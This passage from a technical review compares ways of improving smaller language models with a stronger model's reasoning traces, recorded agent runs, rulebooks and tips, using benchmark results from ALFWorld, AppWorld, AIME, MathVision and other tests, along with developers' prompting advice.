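| GPQA, DeepSeek 7B | 51.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek 14B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
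| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

Each score is an average of five runs. AIME has only 30 problems, so solving one more in a single run raises that run's score by 3.3 points and the average by 0.67. GPT-4.1's gain of 14 points amounts to about four more problems solved per run, and o1-mini's gain to less than one. If the 150 attempts behind a score of 40% were independent, the score would have a standard error of 4 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of nearly 6. The true run-to-run noise is smaller, because a model solves some problems every time and others never. Still, the gains of 4 to 6 points from plain I2S on AIME are close to what chance could produce, while GPT-4.1's 14-point gain is well above it.

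The I2S+ scores are somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues ran up to three rounds of self-correction and reported the best round's score for each model and test, but a user would not know in advance which round to stop at. For example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.7% on AIME after one round and 40.7% after two. In their introduction, they also report that I2S+ raised the 7-billion-weight model's AIME score by 12.0 points, but the gain calculated from the scores in their results is 9.3 points.

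It is even harder to tell how much of the gain comes from DeepSeek-R1. Self-Refine, which uses no example, beat plain I2S for all three models on GPQA and for the 14-billion-weight model on AIME. Answering 32 times and taking the majority, also without an example, beat I2S+ for all three models on AIME, and Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly as much computation as I2S+. The experiments lack a version of I2S in which the student lists useful techniques without reading any example, or reads one of its own solutions. Without that control, the gains could come mostly from making the student think about the question several times. This is a likely explanation for GPT-4.1, which does not write a long private chain of thought by default and so has the most to gain from extra reasoning.

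Results on open-ended questions were mixed. With I2S+, the 14-billion-weight model's score on general questions rose from 57.7% to 68.4%, while the 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 51.3% to 49.3%. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers and graded the replies, so these scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1.

### Why many shorter examples helped

Qwen3-8B appears to have been a student in both studies. It lost accuracy when given one to three of R1's traces but improved when Chung and colleagues added more worked solutions, so the student's ability cannot explain the different results. Any of several other differences between the studies could matter.

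Chung and colleagues fitted 128 worked solutions into a prompt of at most 131,000 tokens, which allows about 1,000 tokens per solution, a sixth of the average AIME trace. Reasoning traces also contain guesses, checks and abandoned approaches that textbook solutions leave out, so a student model has more wrong steps to copy and the method is harder to find.

How the examples are chosen may matter even more. Wang and colleagues always supplied the most similar question, assuming it would be the most useful. But on reasoning tasks, Chung and colleagues found that the most similar examples did worse than unselected ones, for both reasoning models and ordinary ones. Semantic misleading happens when an example is worded like the new question but has a different solution. Correct solutions did help when Ning and colleagues gave students a solution to the same problem with different numbers, but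 public collections rarely contain such a close variant of a new competition problem. Wang and colleagues did not test unrelated traces, so they cannot tell whether the long traces or the close resemblance caused the harm.

The papers also use different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared each prompt with an empty one, while the comparisons by Chung and colleagues mostly start at 16 examples. A model could lose accuracy with the first few examples and recover some or all of it by the hundredth, so the two papers' results could both be correct.

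*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) supports part of Wang and colleagues' result. It found that one worked example consistently worked better than several for reasoning models. It also reports that worked examples reduced excessive reflection, in which a model repeatedly rechecks the same step, by about 90% in some cases.

Examples do help reasoning models when they supply information that the models cannot work out by thinking. *MatheMagic* (2025) gives models mathematics questions under an altered rule, which they have to infer from solved examples. Without examples, models scored around 20%. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights learned nothing from the examples. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment,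 and its accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The border between "positive" and "strongly positive" is a convention that a model cannot work out by reasoning. But the peak at 30 is probably partly luck, because R1's F1 score, a related measure, was 81.3% with 10 examples, 91.4% with 30 and 83.4% with 50.

An AIME problem contains everything a student needs to solve it, and a reasoning model has already learned many methods for such problems. A trace about another problem mostly competes with those methods.

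### What developers recommend

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples. It gave no figures to support this, and R1's results on Amazon reviews show that the advice does not hold for every task.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o-series models such as o3 and o4-mini, is less strict. It advises users to try a prompt without examples first, then add a few if they have complex requirements for the output. The examples should closely match the instructions, because discrepancies may produce poor results. The guide also advises against chain-of-thought prompts, but it means requests such as "think step by step", which are unnecessary for a model that already reasons that way. OpenAI now files this guide under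 its legacy products.

OpenAI's newer guides offer little advice on worked examples for reasoning. *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers its latest models, recommends instructions on writing style, finishing tasks, coding and visual design, but makes no recommendation about such examples. *Prompt engineering*, a general guide, recommends a handful of varied examples to steer a model toward a new task, but its illustration is a classifier that labels product reviews as positive, negative or neutral.

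Google recommends examples the most strongly. Its *Prompt design strategies* recommends that users always include them, mainly to control the format, phrasing and scope of the reply, but warns that too many can make the model follow them too closely. For its thinking models, Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* advises starting with general instructions and a simple prompt, then watching how the model approaches the task.

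Anthropic has changed its advice on what to put in an example. Its *Extended thinking tips*, from 2025, suggested that users write sample reasoning inside special tags for Claude to imitate in its private reasoning, but added that leaving Claude free to think in its own way might work better. *Prompting best practices*, which covers Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, states that examples do work with reasoning turned on. It recommends that each example contain a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, which leaves out the long trace. This format is close to what the extraction stage of Insight-to-Solve produces, although Anthropic publishes no measurements with the advice. The guide also recommends varying the examples so that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns. For most reasoning tasks, it prefers a general instruction such as "think thoroughly"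 to a handwritten plan, because Claude's own reasoning is often better than the steps a person would prescribe.

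## Recorded runs of a stronger agent as examples

An agent's task usually leaves out information that the student needs to solve it, unlike a competition problem. An agent that has to put a heated egg on a table must first find out which commands the simulated kitchen accepts, where the eggs are and how the microwave works. A stronger agent's trajectory, the full record of what it saw, reasoned and did, contains such information.

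*In-Context Distillation with Self-Consistency Cascades* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) records runs of a teacher model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and puts parts of them in the prompt of a student model, OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini. It repeats the experiment with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B as the student. One benchmark, ALFWorld, describes a house in text and has the agent type commands to clean, heat, cool or move objects. In the other, AppWorld, the agent writes Python code that operates nine simulated apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. A typical task is to request $13 from a friend on Venmo with a note. The paper records 500 teacher runs on ALFWorld and 147 on AppWorld, then tests the students on 134 and 168 different tasks, respectively.

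### Finding the right steps in old runs

Each stored run contains a goal, the teacher's plan and, for every step, an observation, the reasoning and an action. A small model embeds the goal, the plan and each step's reasoning separately, and a program uses these embeddings to search the stored runs.

The student first reads the plans from the runs with the most similar goals and writes its own plan. At every later step, the program scores the stored steps by averaging three cosine similarities:

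$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\cos(g, g') + \cos(p, p') + \cos(r, r')\big]$$

Here g, p and r are the embeddings of the student's goal, plan and reasoning, and g′, p′ and r′ are the teacher's. (The pseudocode uses the current observation in place of the reasoning.)

Suppose the student has picked up a mug and reasons that it must now heat it. In one stored run, the teacher heats an apple, and the similarities are 0.7 for the goal, 0.8 for the plan and 0.9 for the reasoning, an average of 0.8. In another, the teacher picks up a mug to put it on a desk. The goal is a closer match at 0.8, but the plan scores 0.5 and the reasoning 0.3, an average of 0.53. With these invented numbers, the student would read how the teacher heated the apple.

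The program copies the best-matching steps into the prompt along with the steps around them, usually three to five steps from each run. It takes extracts from six runs on ALFWorld and three on AppWorld, and searches again at the next step. The prompt presents every extract as part of a successful run, but some of the AppWorld examples probably come from failed runs, because the store apparently holds a run for each of the 147 tasks and the teacher failed about one in six test tasks.

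### Success with the examples alone

The table gives success rates in per cent. The students worked alone, without any calls to the teacher during the test.

| Benchmark and student | No examples | Teacher's runs as examples | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 18 | 87 | 89 | 97% |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 87 | 89 | 95% |
| AppWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 28 | 55 | 83 | 49% |
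| AppWorld, Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 32 | 83 | 29% |

With its teacher's recorded runs as examples, GPT-4.1-mini solved about 117 ALFWorld tasks, up from about 24 without them and two or three fewer than its teacher. It also took 12 steps per task instead of 27. Without examples, the full-size GPT-4.1 solved 75% of ALFWorld tasks and 51% of AppWorld tasks, but it cost more than twice as much as the smaller model with examples on ALFWorld and nearly four times as much on AppWorld.

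### Calling the teacher when answers disagree

Sarukkai and colleagues emphasise results from a larger system that can also call the teacher during a task. At each step, the program samples the student's next action three times with the same examples in the prompt. If the three actions are identical, it carries out the first. If they differ, the teacher chooses the action for that step and the student resumes at the next one. Different Python code can do the same thing, so on AppWorld GPT-4.1-mini also judges whether the three actions are equivalent.

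The table separates the two mechanisms for GPT-4.1-mini. Costs are percentages of the cost of running the teacher throughout.

| Set-up | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | AppWorld success | AppWorld cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 18 | 31 | 28 | 9 |
| Teacher calls, no examples | 63 | 42 | 41 | 30 |
| Examples, no teacher calls | 87 | 43 | 55 | 15 |
| Examples and teacher calls | 96 | 41 | 66 | 29 |
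| Teacher throughout | 89 | 100 | 83 | 100 |

Using teacher calls along with the examples raised success by 9 points on ALFWorld, where the teacher chose 4% of the actions, and by 11 points on AppWorld, where it chose 22%. Sarukkai and colleagues describe the AppWorld result as 79% of the teacher's accuracy (66% against 83%). The combined system closed 69% of the gap between the student alone and the teacher, but that includes the effect of the actions the teacher chose.

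On ALFWorld, the combined system did better than the teacher because the teacher had worked without examples. When Sonnet 4.5 received extracts from its own earlier runs, its success rate rose from 89% to 94%.

Agreement shows only that the student is consistent, so the system doesn't call the teacher when the student makes the same mistake three times. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, the combined system succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 71% for the teacher and 6% for the student alone. Giving all of these tasks to the teacher raised overall success to 78%, at 71% of the teacher's cost. But this requires knowing in advance which tasks are hard, and the benchmark's creators had labelled them by hand.

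### When the recorded runs pay for themselves

Recording the runs costs money before the student saves any. If C_demo is the cost of the recordings, and C_teacher and C_student are the costs of one task with each set-up, the savings cover the recordings after

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{demo}}}{C_{\text{teacher}} - C_{\text{student}}}$$

tasks. On ALFWorld, the teacher costs $0.059 per task, so 500 recordings cost $29.50. The combined system costs $0.024 per task and saves $0.035, and 29.50 / 0.035 is about 843 tasks. With examples alone, a task costs $0.026 and the break-even point is about 894. On AppWorld, 147 recordings cost $86.73 and the combined system saves $0.42 per task, so it breaks even after 207 tasks, though it also completes fewer of them than the teacher would.

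These break-even points assume that the recorded tasks have no value of their own. *Inference-Time Distillation*, the version of the paper listed for ICLR 2026, suggests running the teacher on a small part of a job and the student on the rest. The teacher's runs then complete work that was needed anyway, so the savings start with the student's first task.

The reported savings may be too high, because Sarukkai and colleagues left prompt caching out of their costs. An agent's program resends the history at every step, so most of the teacher's input is text it has just read. On AppWorld, the teacher reads about 185,000 tokens per task over 20 steps. If nine-tenths of them came from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, and the rest cost 1.25 times the normal price, the teacher's cost would fall from $0.589 to about $0.15 per task. The combined system costs $0.17 without caching, and caching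 would save it little. A cache covers a prompt only up to the first change, and the retrieved examples, which change at every step, come near the beginning of the student's prompt. This rough estimate suggests that the combined system's saving on AppWorld could disappear, though the student with examples alone, at $0.089, would still be cheaper than the teacher.

### How many runs, and how much of each

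A single retrieved extract raised GPT-4.1-mini from 18% to 75% on ALFWorld and from 28% to 49% on AppWorld. With four extracts, it reached 86% on ALFWorld. Using up to ten added at most 2 more points, while the cost kept rising. On AppWorld, it peaked at 57% with five extracts, but results with three to seven extracts ranged from 52% to 57%, which is about the variation chance would produce with 168 tasks.

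A store of 100 recorded runs also worked nearly as well as one of 500, with GPT-4.1-mini solving 84% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 87%. Adding runs lowered the student's cost from 58% of the teacher's with 20 stored runs to 43% with 500, because closer matches led it to finish in fewer steps.

To test how much of each run the student needs, Sarukkai and colleagues compared short extracts, chosen again at each step, with whole runs chosen once at the start. The student succeeded on 87% of ALFWorld tasks with either method, and on 55% of AppWorld tasks with extracts and 54% with whole runs. Extracts cost 43% as much as the teacher on ALFWorld and 15% on AppWorld, while whole runs cost 54% and 24%. The parts of a run that did not match the current step apparently did not improve success.

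Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* that whole runs were more effective than extracts on AppWorld. Their extracts were smaller, at most two per step, each with the matching step and the one after it, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Adding a second whole run raised the cost per task by 40%, while extracts generally improved results at very little extra cost. Gupta and colleagues recommend using as many whole runs as possible and then adding a few extracts.

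### Why the gain is large here

This is partly because the tasks share their structure. ALFWorld has only six kinds of task, and heating an apple takes nearly the same sequence of commands as heating a mug. Similar goals in ALFWorld usually have similar solutions, so choosing examples by similarity works, although it failed on competition mathematics.

The runs also contain facts about the environment that a capable model could not have deduced, such as which commands the house accepts and the names and arguments of the app functions. Gupta and colleagues tell the agent in the prompt that the functions stay the same between tasks, so it need not look up the specification of any function already shown in an example.

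Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o its own recorded runs as examples, and most of the gain came from general familiarity with the environment. On 168 AppWorld tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 35.1% of the time with no example, 50.6% with one run written by a person, 58.9% with a randomly chosen run of its own, and 64.0% with its run for the most similar task. A random run therefore gave 24 of the 29 points. On harder tasks involving apps missing from all the recorded runs, their best choice of runs gave 38.7%, against 33.6% with the hand-written run, so the agent had learned something about working in this environment that was not tied to one app.

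The results for the two student models in Sarukkai and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. Llama 3.3 beat GPT-4.1-mini by 32 points on ALFWorld without examples, but both reached 87% with them. If the gap had come mainly from reasoning ability, the examples would probably not have closed it. The teacher, Sonnet 4.5, also improved when given its own runs as examples, which is even clearer evidence because it had no stronger model to learn from.

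The prompt may partly explain GPT-4.1-mini's very low starting score of 18% on ALFWorld. In an earlier study by the same lead author, the ALFWorld prompt did not list the allowed actions, so the agent could learn them only from the examples. If the later experiment also left out the list, the 18% partly measures how well the model guesses commands, and the 69-point gain overstates what the teacher's skill contributed.

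The student has to work out for itself any step that the recorded runs do not show. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to remove a set of songs from a Spotify queue. The teacher deleted them from back to front, because each deletion moves the later songs up one position, and an agent that starts at the front and keeps using the original positions can skip songs. The student failed the task. It had an example that retrieved the queue, but none that deleted songs from it.

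Procedures that cover only some types of task can hurt an agent's performance on others. In *MetaDecomp* (2026), an ALFWorld agent received procedures learned only from tasks that involved fetching an object and putting it somewhere. When it also had to cool or clean the object, it tended to skip that step and put the object down too early.

The gains also shrink when each task has its own demands or the runs come from another environment. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, gave GPT-4o whole recorded runs as examples and raised its success on ALFWorld from 42% to 74%. On a travel-planning benchmark, the same method raised GPT-4o's score for common-sense requirements from 71.9 to 76.0 but lowered its score for hard constraints from 12.9 to 8.3. Hard constraints such as budget differ between travellers, so one traveller's itinerary is a poor guide to meeting another's.

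In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5-mini coding agent raw runs only from coding benchmarks other than the one it was being tested on. Its average score over six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 53.4%, but its score fell from 31.5% to 27.0% on tasks in a command-line terminal and from 66.7% to 58.3% on machine-learning research tasks. The agent sometimes copied exact commands that did not work in the new setting. Summaries of runs avoid some of these errors, but in *MemCollab* (2026), summaries of a larger agent's runs slightly lowered a smaller agent's score on mathematics.

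### Runs recorded by the student itself

Sarukkai and colleagues did not test a student that reads its own recorded runs, so their results cannot show that the runs had to come from a stronger model.

The closest substitute for a study of a stronger agent's runs is *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), in which GPT-4o-mini used its own successful runs as examples. With 18 human-provided ALFWorld runs, it solved 73% of the test tasks. It then attempted training tasks and added only its successful runs to the examples. Its success rate rose to 84% after 100 training tasks and 89% after 3,500. The larger GPT-4o scored 88% with the human-provided runs alone. GPT-4o-mini's gains were smaller on two other benchmarks, from 75% to 79% on database queries and from 55% to 64% on a game of combining elements.

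These ALFWorld results are close to GPT-4.1-mini's with Sonnet 4.5's runs, which were 84% with 100 runs and 87% with 500. The comparison is loose because the students differ and GPT-4o-mini started with human-provided examples. Still, it gives little reason to think that having a stronger model produce the runs mattered on ALFWorld once the student had a stock of successful ones. On AppWorld, GPT-4o gained 29 points from its own runs in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, and GPT-4.1-mini gained 27 from its teacher's. Gupta and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's runs to the smaller GPT-4o mini, which scored 14.3 points higher with them than with the hand-written run, but they did not report a test with the small model's own runs.

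A teacher may matter more at the start. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian found that their agent did worse on the element game without human-provided examples, even after 4,000 training tasks. On ALFWorld, Sonnet 4.5 is a cheaper source of first examples than GPT-4.1-mini alone. Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.059 per attempt and succeeds 89% of the time, or about 7 cents per success. GPT-4.1-mini costs about $0.018 per attempt but initially succeeds only 18% of the time, or about 10 cents per success.

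On AppWorld, successful runs would cost about 18 cents each from the student, GPT-4.1-mini, and about 71 cents each from the teacher, Sonnet 4.5. But the student's successes would be mostly on easy tasks, because it solves 51% of the easiest group and only 6% of the hardest, while the teacher solves 71% of the hardest. Retries could narrow that difference. GPT-4o solved only 35% of the test tasks without examples, but it solved 141 of the 147 AppWorld tasks that Gupta and colleagues used for recording when it had repeated attempts, a program to check the results and its own earlier successes as examples. Whether a model as weak as GPT-4.1-mini could build a comparable store this way is untested. The teacher's runs are most likely to be worth their price on the hardest AppWorld tasks.

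## Strategies and lessons written by a stronger model

A recorded run covers one environment and a worked solution covers one problem, but a teacher can also write general advice for a whole class of problems. In Insight-to-Solve, the student drew such advice from one example for one question. In the methods below, a model writes the advice in advance, and the student reads the same rules, or a selection of them, with every new question. The text is usually short, and people can read and correct it. But the model writing it has to decide which parts of a solution are general, and a strong model may pick rules that a weak one cannot apply.

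### A rulebook from labelled examples

Badhe and Shah (2026), in *Prompt-Level Distillation*, turned a strong model's reasoning into a rulebook for classification tasks. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models were the teachers, and the smallest student was Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights. The method has four steps:

1. Extract. Gemini 3 Flash reads one training example together with its correct label, works out why the label is right, and restates the reasoning as a general rule without names. Its instructions explain that a very small model will read the rule, so the rule should be a yes-or-no check, such as whether certain words appear.
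2. Group. A program compares the embeddings of all the rules and groups those that are close together. It discards rules with too few neighbours, which probably apply to only one example. Gemini 3 Pro then merges each group into a single instruction.
3. Correct. The student answers the training questions with the instructions in its prompt. Gemini 3 Pro reads a sample of the student's mistakes and successes and revises the instructions. This repeats until the student's error rate stops falling.
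4. Use. The full list goes into the system prompt, the standing text before every question, and the student answers without writing out any reasoning.

The method was tested on three datasets. StereoSet was built to measure social bias, but here the student only has to say whether a sentence with a blank in it is about gender, race, profession or religion. In Contract-NLI, the student reads a confidentiality agreement and decides whether it supports, contradicts or does not mention a claim. LogiQA consists of logic questions from examinations. The table gives accuracy in per cent for LogiQA and macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for the other two. Macro-F1 scores each label on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

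| Model and set-up | StereoSet | Contract-NLI | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, question only | 57 | 67 | 67 |
| Gemma, five random examples | 75 | 70 | 66 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on the teacher's reasoning | 89 | 76 | 67 |
| Gemma, prompt rewritten by TextGrad | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Gemma, teacher's rules | 90 | 83 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, question only | 92 | 77 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with rules | 93 | 86 | 84 |

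TextGrad is an older method in which a model criticises a prompt and rewrites it. The rules beat it on all three tests. They closed 94% of Gemma's gap to its teacher on StereoSet and 23% on LogiQA. On Contract-NLI, they beat fine-tuning by 7 points, and Gemma with the rules did better than Gemini 3 Flash without them.

A student cannot outperform its teacher by learning only what the teacher already knew, so some of the improvement must come from the 7,191 labelled training examples. The teacher improved by 9 points when it used rules itself, which supports this. Contract-NLI checks every contract against the same 17 claims, for example that the party receiving confidential information may keep copies. The program sorted the rules into 17 groups, so the finished rulebook is close to a manual for labelling those claims.

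The conflicts among the first rules show what the labels contributed. When a contract required the return of information "upon request" and the claim was that the information must be returned when the contract ends, one rule gave the label "entailment" and another gave "not mentioned". Better legal reasoning could not settle which was right, because the answer depends on how strictly the annotators read the claim. The correction step also restored rare labels. The first rule about reverse engineering had no condition for "contradiction", so a student that followed it could never give that label. The revised rule adds one for contracts that allow reverse engineering in some circumstances.

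StereoSet is similar. Its rules fit in a few lines and count a nationality as race and a caste as religion. Gemma surely knew what these words meant, and it learned from the rules which label the dataset expects.

The rules helped much less on logic questions, which have no such conventions. Gemma gained 3 points on LogiQA, or about 20 of the 651 test questions, and Mistral Small 3.1, a student with 24 billion weights, scored 56% with or without the rules. Badhe and Shah expect rules to be similarly limited on tasks such as arithmetic and proofs, where a model has to write out intermediate steps that no fixed list can contain.

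The Contract-NLI rules add 4,630 tokens to every question. Badhe and Shah did not have Gemma write a rulebook from the same labelled examples, so their results cannot show how much the teacher's greater ability mattered.

### Tips from the student's own mistakes

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *TED*. Their teacher was Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and their main student was Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images as well as text. The teacher maintains a set of tips, called the experience E, that always appears in the student's prompt.

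For each training problem x with correct answer y, the student makes five attempts, τ₁ to τ₅, with the current tips in its prompt. The teacher solves the problem separately, and its solution τ_T serves as a reference only if the answer is right. Each model shortens its own reasoning to premises, steps and a conclusion. The teacher then gives each attempt a judgement r and edits the store:

$$E \leftarrow \text{Update}\big(E;\; x,\, y,\, \{\tau_i\},\, \tau_T,\, \{r_i\}\big)$$

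The teacher updates the store of tips with edits in plain language. It can add, modify or delete a tip, or leave the store unchanged.

The store may hold at most 15 tips and 4,000 tokens. The student reports which tips it used on each problem, and a program gives each tip the score log(1 + u), where u is its number of reported uses. When the store is full, the most-used tips stay, and the teacher merges, rewrites or deletes others. Ranking tips by u alone would give the same order. Use is an imperfect sign of value, because the student may often cite a tip that does not help, and older tips have had more chances to be used.

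The tips helped much only after this pruning. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the student scored 62.7% without tips, 70.2% with the pruned store and 59.4% with a store that was never pruned. The unpruned list was therefore worse than no advice, even though a stronger model wrote it and most of its tips were reasonable. Keeping a random selection of tips gave 63.2%, hardly better than using none.

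The next table shows the student's MathVision accuracy, in per cent, with tips written by different authors. All the authors had the correct answers to the training problems.

| What Qwen3-VL-8B had in its prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 62.7 |
| Successful worked examples | 63.1 |
| Tips it wrote itself | 65.6 |
| Tips by a DeepSeek model | 68.1 |
| Tips by Kimi-K2.5 | 70.2 |
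| Tips by GPT-5.2 | 71.9 |

The student gained 2.9 points from its own tips and another 4.6 from Kimi-K2.5's, so the stronger author accounted for about 60% of the gain. The advantage of a stronger author is much clearer here than for worked examples, where students usually did about as well with their own. One reason is probably that finding the error in a failed attempt and stating a general remedy is harder than writing out a solution. A stronger teacher also solves more of the training problems, so it has more correct references to compare with the student's attempts. Yuan and colleagues do not report how much the scores change with a different sample of training problems, but the scores for four tip authors all fit the same pattern.

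Tips from text-only problems also worked on problems with pictures, with a score of 69.2% on MathVision. Tips from picture problems helped little on text-only problems. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 67.3% without tips, 68.6% with tips from picture problems and 73.3% with tips from text-only problems. The larger gain, 6 points, is fewer than two of the 30 AIME problems per run. Larger students gained less. For example, the 235-billion-weight Qwen3-VL rose only from 74.6% to 76.2% on MathVision.

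### Tips against fine-tuning

TED used 100 training problems, and its advantage over fine-tuning depends on the training set being that small. This table compares the student's MathVision accuracy (%) after each method.

| Training problems | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips in the prompt | 70.2 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Fine-tuning hardly improved the student with 100 problems, but it beat the tips with 500 or more. Fifteen tips can hold only limited information, so thirty times as many problems raised the score with tips by just 2.3 points. Oddly, fine-tuning scored 72.9% with the full set of 3,940 problems, less than with 3,000.

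Yuan and colleagues also report that TED costs 23 times less than fine-tuning on 100 problems, $12.60 against $288. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.2 points in that setting, so it is a poor use of money with so little data. With thousands of problems, a developer would be choosing between TED's lower cost and fine-tuning's higher accuracy.

### Lessons that suit only their author

In TED, the teacher reads the student's attempts before it writes anything. A teacher can also draw lessons from its own work alone. *MemCollab* tested whether a smaller model can use such lessons, with agents that write and run Python code to solve problems. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights each worked through up to 1,000 training problems from a dataset. The lessons from a single model give the type of problem, the steps and a reusable template for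 the answer.

The second kind of lesson comes from comparing two models' attempts at the same problem. The stronger model's attempt counts as the good one unless it was wrong and the other was right. The stronger model writes down what the good attempt did and what the bad one did wrong, in the form "enforce this, avoid that". One lesson came from a probability problem in which the weaker attempt treated dependent events as independent. For a new question, a program looks through the lessons that came from comparisons involving the student on the same category of problem. It gives the student the lessons from the three most similar problems.

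The table shows accuracy in per cent for the two small students. MATH500 tests competition mathematics, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

| Lessons in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | Llama 3 8B, MATH500 | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 42.7 | 27.4 | 73.0 |
| From its own attempts | 60.0 | 42.7 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
| From the 32B model's attempts | 50.6 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 56.6 |
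| From comparing two of its own attempts | 58.4 | 73.3 | 23.6 | 61.0 |
| From comparing its attempts with the 32B model's | 67.0 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 74.4 |

With lessons drawn from comparing the two models' attempts, Qwen2.5-7B beat the 63.8% that the 32-billion-weight model scored on MATH500 without lessons. With the larger model's own lessons, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 52.2% to 50.6%, a loss of 8 questions in 500, which is too few to prove that the lessons did harm. The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B's own lessons is stronger, because it answered 47 more questions correctly with those than with the larger model's. The larger model's lessons clearly harmed Llama, which lost 43 questions on MATH500 and 82 on GSM8K. But Llama also lost 49 questions on GSM8K with its own lessons, so the template format must have caused part of the damage.

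*MemCollab* explains the pattern by supposing that every attempt combines the reasoning a problem requires with the habits of the model that solved it. Lessons from one model carry both, so they may be useless or confusing to a model with different habits. Comparing two attempts at the same problem shows what made one of them succeed.

Three other results in the study complicate this account. First, a weaker partner also helped. When Qwen2.5-7B shared comparisons with Llama 3 8B, which solves about half as many MATH500 problems, its score rose 11.6 points to 63.8%, compared with a gain of 14.8 points with the 32-billion-weight partner. Second, on HumanEval nearly all the gain came from comparing two of the student's own attempts. Third, the comparisons helped even when the bad attempt was labeled as the good one. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.9% alone, 57.6%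 with the normal lessons, and 52.9% with the labels reversed, which is about half of the gain. Some of the benefit therefore comes from reading cautions about a type of problem, whether or not they point to the right method.

Dynamic Cheatsheet, the strongest competing method, also needed no partner model. It has a model keep and edit its own notes as it works. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.0% on MATH500 with this method, one point less than with the comparisons. On the two programming tests, it did worse than with no notes.

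The ability of the model that wrote lessons from the comparisons did matter. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4% on HumanEval with lessons from the 32-billion-weight model, 65.9% with its own and 63.4% with those from Llama 3 8B. All three scores are far above its unaided 42.7%, but as in TED, the model that was best at analyzing other models' mistakes wrote the most useful lessons.

### Whose mistakes and whose words

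Advice has a source (the attempts it draws on) and an author (the model that writes it). Studies that compare "own" and "transferred" lessons often change only one of these. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote all the main prompts. The researchers ran each small student with and without its private reasoning and collected the cases where reasoning had turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. GPT-5.4-mini explained each case, and GPT-5.4 condensed the explanations into a few sentences of advice. Students gained an average of 3.5 points from advice based on their own records and 1.3 from advice based on another model's. Since GPT-5.4 wrote both kinds of advice, the difference comes from the source alone.

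The difference between sources varied by task. The first row shows the gain, in points, from advice about the student's own errors, and the second row shows the gain from advice about another student's errors.

| Source of the advice | Predicting exceptions | Writing programs | Predicting inputs | Predicting outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own errors | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Another student's errors | 4.4 | 2.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

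Predicting whether a program will crash, and with which error, relies on checks that any model can use, such as whether the code compares a word with a number. There are no such standard checks for finding an input that produces a given output, and advice based on another model's errors did not help on that task on average.

The researchers also replaced both GPT models with one of three small models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-4B, to write the advice, and left everything else the same. Accuracy fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points on exceptions and by 3.8 to 11.4 points on inputs. GPT's advice had raised accuracy on those tasks by 6.0 and 3.5 points, so advice from a small model gave little or no gain on exceptions and a loss on inputs.

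In one pair of students, advice based on Gemma-4-E4B's errors raised the smaller Gemma-4-E2B's score by 4.2 points, while advice based on E2B's errors lowered E4B's score by 2.4. Across all pairs, advice based on another model's errors fixed 47% of the errors that only the model receiving it had made, but only 21% of those that both models had made. This may be because a model that can solve a problem can give more useful advice about it, but the problems that only one model fails are probably also easier, which would produce the same difference.

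*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) changed both the source and the author at once. The task is to predict which anti-seizure drugs a doctor in Uganda prescribed, based on the notes from that visit and earlier ones. The model names three drug combinations and is right if one of them exactly matches the prescription. General-purpose models tended to follow Western prescribing habits, but Uganda's national formulary supplies valproate, and doctors there prescribe it more often than newer drugs that patients may be unable to get.

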